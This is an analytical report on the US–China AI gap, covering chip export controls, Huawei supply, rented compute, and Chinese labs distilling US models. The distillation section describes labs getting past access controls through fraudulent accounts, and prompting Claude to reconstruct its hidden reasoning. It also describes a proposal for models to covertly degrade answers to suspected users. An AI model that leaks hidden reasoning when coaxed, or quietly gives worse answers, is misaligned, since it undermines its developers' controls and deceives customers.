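On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The formal rule took effect on 15 January 2026, the day before CNBC published its interview with Hassabis.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that officials would refuse a licence with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. Memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, must be under 21,000. The H200's total is about 15,800. Blackwell chips are about two and a half times as fast, so they are well over the limit.

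The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

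Loveless explains in *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* that the US government also takes a 25% cut. The presumption of refusal still applies to faster chips, and to H200s for Chinese companies' sites in most other countries.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

Few H200s reached China, and Beijing seems to have been the main obstacle. When Washington published the rule in January, David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne, 2026, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). A lack of American approvals does not fully explain this, because Washington had already granted some (Quaggin, 2026, *US says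 Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Kessler had even pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Beijing relaxed its block in August and let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence is thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them must stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

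### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that can't buy Blackwell chips can rent time on them in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries. The rule takes effect after 90 days, in mid-February 2027, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

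McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips, helped prompt the change.

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies can't normally get a licence for Blackwell chips anywhere. They can buy H200s if both governments agree, and the rental rule takes effect in about ten weeks.

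### How much can Huawei supply?

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Researchers compare its chips with Nvidia's by counting H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak operations per second divided by those of an Nvidia H100. This measure ignores differences in memory, software and the links between chips.

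Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Somala and Bye (2026) round the ratio to 25 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

Huawei's newest Ascend chip, the 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI rates it below Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, which counts as 0.76 of an H100. Taiwan's TSMC made much of the silicon for the 910C, but Huawei depends mainly on China's SMIC for the 950. SMIC's process is less mature, and Huawei probably made the pieces of silicon smaller so that fewer would have defects.

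The supply of memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. A model must read its parameters from memory to generate each token, so slow memory leaves the rest of the chip idle. The best AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

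| Ascend chips expected in 2026 | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only one chip in six will have Chinese HBM. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, even though Chinese production is growing fast. Shilov (2026) reported in September that Huawei had already shelved plans to sell its AI chips globally because it couldn't meet demand at home (*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

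Huawei's 950DT compares better with Nvidia's chips on memory bandwidth, which matters more for serving chatbot users than for training new models. Its memory is about as fast as an H100's, and Epoch AI estimates that the chip offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300.

### Training and serving models on Chinese chips

Training is also harder on Chinese chips because tens of thousands of them have to work on the same calculation for weeks, and slow links between them or faulty software can hold up the whole run. When a company serves users, it can run many separate copies of a model, and a fault in one doesn't stop the others.

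DeepSeek's experience fits this pattern. When it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By December 2026, however, DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for V4.1 Flash, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*.

The best counterexample is LongCat 2.0, a model with about a trillion parameters that the Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. The cluster was large enough. If the chips were 910Cs running at 30% of their peak speed, they would need less than five days to do as many operations as it took to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Keeping the chips working together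 would have been the hard part, and if Meituan managed it, Chinese software has improved a great deal since DeepSeek's attempt.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that developers are beginning to train models on Chinese chips. But Epoch AI describes the chips' software as buggy and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

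### The Horinger data centre

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, but has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Cottier and Bye (2026) made this estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They identified the cooling equipment on satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside.

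They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That interval puts the 7% figure between about 3% and 12%. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, but no site they examined comes close to Colossus 2.

Horinger also needs around three times as much power as Blackwell chips for the same arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the computers' power at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use raises running costs more than it limits how much computing Huawei can provide.

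### How a shortage of chips slows a lab

The chip shortage most visibly affects the final training run. Epoch AI's table of models lists GPT-5's training compute as about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate it marks as speculative, and Kimi K2 Thinking's as 4.2 × 10²⁴. By these figures, GPT-5 used about 16 times as much compute.

China has enough chips for a training run as large as GPT-5's. At 30% of its peak speed, Horinger could complete a run of that size, 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, in about 32 days. In January 2026, when only one of its buildings was working, the same run would have taken four and a half months. Colossus 2 could do it in a little over two days. But no Chinese lab is known to have all of Horinger to itself, and using the whole site for a month would mean stopping all other work there.

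A shortage probably does more harm before the final training run, when researchers test ideas. Suppose a useful trial takes 1,000 chips for a week. A lab with 100,000 chips can run 100 trials at once, while a lab with 10,000 can run only ten, so it has to guess which ideas are worth testing. It will miss some good ideas and find others later. Parrack argues that the advantage of having more chips grows as AI improves, because a lab can also use them to run AI researchers.

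Serving users takes chips away from both kinds of work. It also brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, so a lab that can't serve all its potential customers has less money for its next model. Reinforcement learning involves much of the same computation as serving, because the model has to generate huge numbers of answers to learn from, more than five million in R1-Zero's case. Chips with fast memory are good at this, which is one reason the H20 was useful to Chinese labs even though it is slow at arithmetic.

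### How long a lag should the compute gap produce?

A 16-fold difference in compute sounds as if it should put a model many years behind. It amounts to much less because the frontier moves so quickly. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows four to five times a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Taking 4.5 for the first figure, the two together are worth 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 times as much compute every year. A lab that knows all the leader's methods but has 13.5 times less compute would therefore be one year behind. More generally:

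lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(13.5)

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing capacity differ because they compare different things. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one, and Parrack puts it at nine to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses five to one.

| Comparison | US advantage | Lag from the formula |
|---|---|---|
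| National compute, AI Futures Project | 5 times | 7 months |
| National compute, Wang | 7 times | 9 months |
| National compute, Parrack | 9 times | 10 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 times | 12 months |
| Training of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16 times | 13 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 times | 15 months |

The national figures are the most relevant to the labs as a group. Huawei's output excludes China's foreign chips, and the largest data centre matters only to whoever can use it. The national figures can still mislead, because no lab has all of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. It pointed out that China could catch up by concentrating more of its chips in one project.

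The formula predicts a lag of about nine months from a sevenfold disadvantage in compute, which is at the top of Wang's estimate of six to nine months. This answers critics of the chip explanation, who often object that a country with so much less compute should be much further behind.

Chinese models have sometimes done better than the formula predicts. Kimi K2 Thinking was under seven months behind on Epoch AI's index when it came out, rather than the predicted 13, and Kimi K3 was only about five months behind. Chinese labs may have more efficient methods, they may have learned from American models' outputs, or they may have more compute than these estimates count. The formula is also crude, and GPT-5's compute could easily be half or double the estimate.

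### Do the labs' accounts and the timing fit?

People at Chinese labs, including Lin Junyang, say that a shortage of chips holds them back. In its planning, Moonshot expects the time between major models to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing. However, companies that miss deadlines also have an incentive to blame the US government.

The timing weakens Z.ai's delay as evidence of a chip shortage. The company missed its planned November release, but the rental rule doesn't take effect until February. The rule can explain the missed date only if data-centre operators cut off Chinese customers early, or if Z.ai held the model back because it expected to lose capacity. The rule would better explain any delays in 2027.

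Chinese progress also doesn't match the record of chip sales very well. The best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose by almost 11 points in the six months after Hassabis's interview, when hardly any H200s were reaching China. If legal imports of Nvidia chips mattered most, Chinese labs should have struggled in that period. An earlier stall seems to fit the chip explanation better, since the score stopped rising in July 2025, three months after the H20 restriction.

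This could still be consistent with a real shortage. Labs need months to turn new chips into a new model, so the gains of early 2026 could reflect chips they obtained in 2025. Huawei's output was also rising, and Chinese companies were renting chips abroad.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese companies may get more compute by renting than from Huawei. They have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is more than Huawei's entire output for the year. The report, which predates the rental rule, forecast that this would rise to the equivalent of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

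Nobody outside the industry can check these figures. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and apparently don't tell the US government either.

Smuggling is even harder to measure. On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, prosecutors unsealed a case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to Introl's *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*. At about $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or half a percent of the rented total. Total smuggling is presumably much larger than this one case.

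Rented and smuggled chips weaken the claim that export controls have left Chinese labs severely short of compute. They also suggest that the labs badly want more, since companies wouldn't pay foreign data centers or risk prosecution for chips they didn't need.

### How much of the shortage do the controls cause?

Even without export controls, Chinese labs would have less compute because they have less money. Chan told Congress that both limited capital and the controls hold them back. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. By the formula above, a company with four and a half times less to spend on the same chips would be about seven months behind, while the national compute gap implies a lag of nine or ten months. By this very rough estimate, ending the controls would shorten the lag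 by only two or three months.

That could understate the controls' effect. Alibaba might invest more if it could buy the chips it wanted, and investors might put more money into Chinese start-ups if those companies had a better chance of leading. The controls also cover chipmaking machines. Without those restrictions, SMIC could make denser chips, and Huawei would be closer to Nvidia.

Supporters of the controls argue that relaxing them would matter much more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for Huawei. Actual sales have been tiny, though, partly because Beijing didn't want the chips. The council also claims, less plausibly, that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less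 than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a 25-fold increase would be enough to match Nvidia's output this year.

The controls may also strengthen Nvidia's Chinese competitors. According to Epoch AI, labs that can't get Nvidia chips could use Huawei's Ascend chips instead, find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them, which would make the next Ascend easier to use. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s makes sense if it wants to encourage this. So far the gains are small, and Epoch AI still considers Huawei's software years behind.

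Good chips aren't sufficient either. The French lab Mistral can buy any chip Nvidia sells, yet Nathan Lambert ranked the Chinese labs Moonshot and Zhipu ahead of every other maker of open-weight models. This shows that some Chinese labs use their resources well. It doesn't show that resources are unimportant, because Mistral also has far less money than the American labs.

### What evidence would settle it?

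The most direct evidence would be the total compute used to develop each new model, including experiments. If Chinese models performed as well as American models of the same age developed with equal compute, a shortage of compute would account for the remaining lag. If they did worse, the cause would have to be something else, such as weaker data or methods. American labs keep their compute totals secret, and most Chinese labs publish at most the compute used in the final training run.

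The H200 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received in August 2026 offer another test. If their models gain on the frontier in 2027 while those of similar Chinese companies without H200s don't, the extra chips are a likely reason. The comparison will be hard to interpret if most of the chips sit unused in Hong Kong.

The rental rule should be a better test because it could take a lot of compute from some labs and little from others. If chips cause most of the lag, labs that rent heavily abroad, like Moonshot, should fall behind labs that have enough hardware at home. If all of them keep pace, either they have found other chips or compute matters less than they say. But American labs are also trying to stop Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, so a slowdown in 2027 could have either cause.

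## How much do Chinese labs gain by training on US models' outputs?

Chinese labs probably gain a few months at most by training on US models' outputs, mainly in skills where American models are clearly ahead. Epoch AI guesses that this training reduces the compute they need severalfold, but some researchers who build models think the benefit is smaller and shrinking. American efforts in 2026 to stop it have not clearly lengthened the Chinese labs' lag.

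### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many tasks to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to predict them token by token. In the original 2015 technique, the student learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. American companies don't show customers those probabilities, so Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, describes today's practice as training on synthetic data.

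Learning from another model's solutions takes less work than finding them by trial and error, because the other model's developer has already run the failed attempts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made more than five million attempts at problems during training, whereas a model trained on another's outputs can start from successful solutions. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages.

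Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that frontier labs also use on their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Anthropic objects when competitors distill its models without permission.

American companies often hide their models' reasoning, which can be more useful for training a student model than the final answer because it shows how to reach that answer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out.

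### The accusations

In a memo sent to the House of Representatives' China committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect American models' outputs, according to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper. OpenAI said accounts linked to those employees had used third-party routers to disguise where their requests came from. It described this as an effort to "free-ride" on American labs' work, according to Taipei Times (2026).

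Eleven days later, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a letter to two senators reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

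| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

The token counts use Lambert's guess about the length of an exchange. For comparison, he says that Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used a set of 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which it learned to imitate worked answers. He thinks Moonshot's and MiniMax's combined total could "meaningfully improve" that part of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's use was too small to matter. DeepSeek's total may not be negligible, since Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1.

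Anthropic says it identified the labs from IP addresses, infrastructure and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other companies saw some of the same activity, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's records.

On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, issued an advisory naming those four companies plus Z.ai and StepFun. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. The agencies alleged, for example, that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They also correctly noted that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the price of distilled data, though it left out the price of all other data too.

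### The replies from China

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, though DeepSeek had earlier denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples for R1. The Chinese government has responded several times. On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral method used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

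The charge of a double standard is partly fair, since Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's outputs. But Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines had a legal way to learn from an open model. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

Distillation can break those terms, but AsiaOne reports that it is not itself illegal. When US officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

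### The American response

The US government's measures have mostly been warnings. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of companies responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The next day the White House issued a memo on "industrial-scale" distillation, and the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, TechRadar reported. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that existing export controls didn't cover the practice.

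The companies themselves can do more to prevent distillation. Anthropic has built systems that look for repetitive requests across many accounts, and it has tightened identity checks. The September advisory also suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

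Altering a model's answers can make them less useful for training other models, at least in experiments. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), a teacher model first reasoned normally and then rewrote its reasoning for this purpose. Student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters performed worse after training on the rewritten reasoning. Telling the teacher to produce unhelpful reasoning in one step barely worked, leaving the student's accuracy within 3% of normal.

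By November, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences had helped to slow Chinese development, according to people familiar with the matter quoted by The Business Times. One said that increasingly effective safeguards had contributed to the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

### How much does a student learn?

DeepSeek's own students give the clearest public measurements. The company used R1's outputs to train several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares their scores:

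| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Largest student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Third-largest student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model trained on R1's outputs achieved most of R1's score on MATH, but little more than a third of it on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, and less than half on GPQA, which tests scientific knowledge. The MATH result alone would make copying look far more effective than it was.

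*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found a similar limit. Its teacher was a system that called a model up to 85 times per problem. A student with 1.7 billion parameters performed well below the teacher no matter how the researchers changed the training data, the length of training or the number of parameters they trained. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. A lab that copies therefore still needs compute, because larger students take more of it to train and run.

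The gain from a strong teacher may also be smaller than it seems, at least early in training. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a student model with 1.7 billion parameters improved its accuracy by 1.5% when it learned from a teacher of its own size, and by 1.3% when the teacher had only 0.7 billion parameters. These experiments used very small models in the first stage of training, but they suggest a lab could get some of the benefit from its own models.

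Epoch AI considered several such cases and tentatively concluded that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. The formula used earlier for the chip shortage equates a 13.5-fold difference in compute with a year, so a threefold saving is worth about five months and a fivefold saving about seven. A saving of just under fourfold would explain why Kimi K2 Thinking was less than seven months behind when its training compute implied a lag of 13 months. But better methods or uncounted chips would explain it equally well, and American labs also distil their own models, which reduces the Chinese labs' relative gain.

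Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important. He explains in *How distillation is used today* that a lab uses a teacher model's answers mainly to give its own model its first reasoning habits or a start in an unfamiliar subject. After that, more of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, and the lab must pay to generate those. A stronger teacher isn't always better, because some answers make a student model worse. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, also thinks distillation gives reasoning a useful start but doubts that Chinese progress would slow much without it.

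A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. The number of exchanges with US models doesn't show how much a Chinese model improved. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the US models' outputs, but no accused lab has published one.

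A lab's spending on experiments is indirect evidence of how much it gains from copying. A lab that copies what works should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern and Z.ai's doesn't, but two labs are too few to draw a conclusion from.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's uneven scores?

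In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The British and American testing institutes had just found K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking, though it came close to them on many general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 lags more at hacking. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set collected from Claude would contain plenty of programming and office work but few examples of hacking.

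That is plausible, but K3 was also weak in mathematics, and Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics problems. A simpler explanation for both weaknesses is that Moonshot may have put most of its effort into agentic and office tasks, as its choice of benchmarks suggests. Moonshot also had little time to respond to American models' sharp improvement at hacking in April.

Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, cites the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample to the White House's claim that distilled models don't match the originals. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's high but uncertain cybersecurity ranking in October is also hard to reconcile with that claim.

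The dates make Fable 5 an unlikely main source for K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot released K3. Freifeld reported that three days after Fable 5's release, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to it and Anthropic turned it off worldwide. Lambert concludes that Fable 5, as a teacher model, "likely had no impact" on K3. Moonshot could still have trained on the outputs of older Claude models, as Anthropic alleges.

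### Does copying set a minimum lag?

A lab can't copy a model until it has access to that model's outputs. If a Chinese lab took one month to collect an American model's answers and three months to train and test its own model, it could match a copied skill no sooner than four months after the American release. If copying were its only way to improve, it would stay close behind but never take the lead.

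Epoch AI's four-month minimum lag seems to fit, but by other counts R1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were each less than two months behind. The minimum lag could be short because a lab can train an existing model on new examples. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A six-month lag is therefore probably longer than copying alone requires, and the shortage of compute better explains the rest.

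A model trained on another model's outputs can still overtake it if it is larger, learns from several models or improves further through reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was partly because Anthropic had trained Sonnet on Opus's outputs. Epoch AI is more doubtful about Chinese labs. It thinks copying mainly helps them catch up, and that to take the lead they would need to find new methods or better data faster than their richer rivals.

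### Did restricting access lengthen the lag in 2026?

If Chinese labs gain a lot from training on American models' outputs, withholding a model should delay the labs that want to copy it. But the delay might increase only their lag behind American labs' internal models, not the lag between public releases.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April is the closest thing to a test, because it restricted access to the model's outputs. scaling01 expected Chinese labs to need 11 months to match Mythos, compared with their usual seven. But Mythos was also an unusually large advance, so it would have been hard to match even if everyone could use it. By July, Kimi K3 was within about four points of Mythos's estimated score on Epoch AI's index.

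The other evidence up to the summer gives the argument little support. Anthropic announced its defences in February, but the campaign it attributes to Alibaba came later and was larger than the three earlier campaigns combined. The gap narrowed during the same months. Either the defences didn't work yet or Chinese labs could advance without the outputs they lost.

GLM-5.5's delay is the first reported case of a restriction slowing a major Chinese model, but the report relies on an anonymous source. The model may have been late for other reasons, such as its size of roughly 3 trillion parameters. The limits on overseas computing probably came too late to cause the delay, even if they took effect on 19 November, as The Business Times reports, rather than in February.

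Interconnected, a technology blog, predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for Chinese labs, and would hurt independent labs more than large companies such as ByteDance, which has its own video data. Labs that are blocked by one US company can also distill another's models. In early December, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese labs were turning to Google's newest models. If Google blocks them too, they can still train on outputs from the strong open-weight models that they and their Chinese competitors have already released.

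## What depends on a lead of a few months?

A lead of about six months would let American labs slow down slightly on their own without falling behind China, but not stop for a year. It gives people who defend computer systems only a few months before a new hacking ability can appear in a model anyone can download. In Washington, supporters of tighter controls, of more exports and of talks with Beijing all cite the short lead, though it doesn't show which of them is right.

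### What Hassabis wants

In Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in AI development if every other company and country joined. He said he thought he would. According to Stellar Moments, he wanted researchers to take the last steps towards AGI together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. He said international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment" and hoped the heads of the leading labs would cooperate if countries did not.

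On a Davos panel with Amodei, Hassabis called international cooperation "vitally needed", for example on minimum safety standards for releasing models. He also said it might be good to go slightly slower than he expected, according to a World Economic Forum transcript of the panel. Shortages could also slow the industry without any agreement. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports Hassabis's view that a lack of parts such as high-bandwidth memory was already limiting how fast AI could grow.

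By June he was warning of a "race to the bottom" among the top labs and asking for "smart regulation", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He published a detailed plan on 14 July, two days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street brokers under government oversight. It would work like this:

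1. The body chooses benchmarks and sets the scores that make a model "Frontier-class", updating them regularly.
2. Labs voluntarily submit such models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before a company can deploy it in the United States.
4. If the danger is serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

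The rules could cover models from any country, open or closed. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the proposed watchdog running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

China's lag creates a problem for the first step. If the qualifying scores rise with the frontier, a model six months behind could escape testing even though it has the same abilities that alarmed testers six months earlier. Separate, fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities would avoid this. Control over access to the American market also gives limited leverage over an open-weight model, because people can download it from a server in another country.

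In the following months, Hassabis continued to support regulation and a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Hassabis said of Amodei's proposal that the "direction is correct", though the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). On 1 December he backed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for AI regulation, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).

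### How long could American labs slow down alone?

A six-month lead can support slowing down, because the leader has some time to spare, or not slowing down, because that time soon runs out. Amodei made the second argument in Davos. When the moderator told him he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and that an agreement with them would be hard to enforce.

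How long the lead would last depends on how much the American labs slow down. Suppose labs in both countries normally improve at the same pace, and the American labs slow to a fraction *f* of that pace while the Chinese labs don't slow down. The lead then shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *f*) months.

| American pace | 3-month lead lasts | 6-month lead lasts | 9-month lead lasts |
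|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Half of normal | 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Three-quarters of normal | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 90% of normal | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |

These figures could be too low, because Chinese labs would have fewer new American methods and outputs to learn from. They could also be too high, because the best Chinese models improved faster in the first half of 2026 than the frontier usually does.

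The table supports Lifland's objection that the lead is far too short for a slowdown of many years. With a six-month lead, American labs could slow down for five years only if they cut their pace by a tenth or less.

Amodei's own steps are much smaller. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 30 November he announced Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay at every American lab would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build the next one, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Researchers could keep working with older models during that wait, so it would delay the next model by less than its full length. If it did stop all work on the next model, two 90-day waits would use up the whole lead.

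### What if China slowed down too?

If both countries slowed equally, neither would gain on the other, and the length of the lead would matter much less. Many people at the labs want some version of this. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter saying that no lab could realistically slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a game in which everyone does better by cooperating, but anyone who cooperates alone loses. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms control, in which each side can check that the other is complying.

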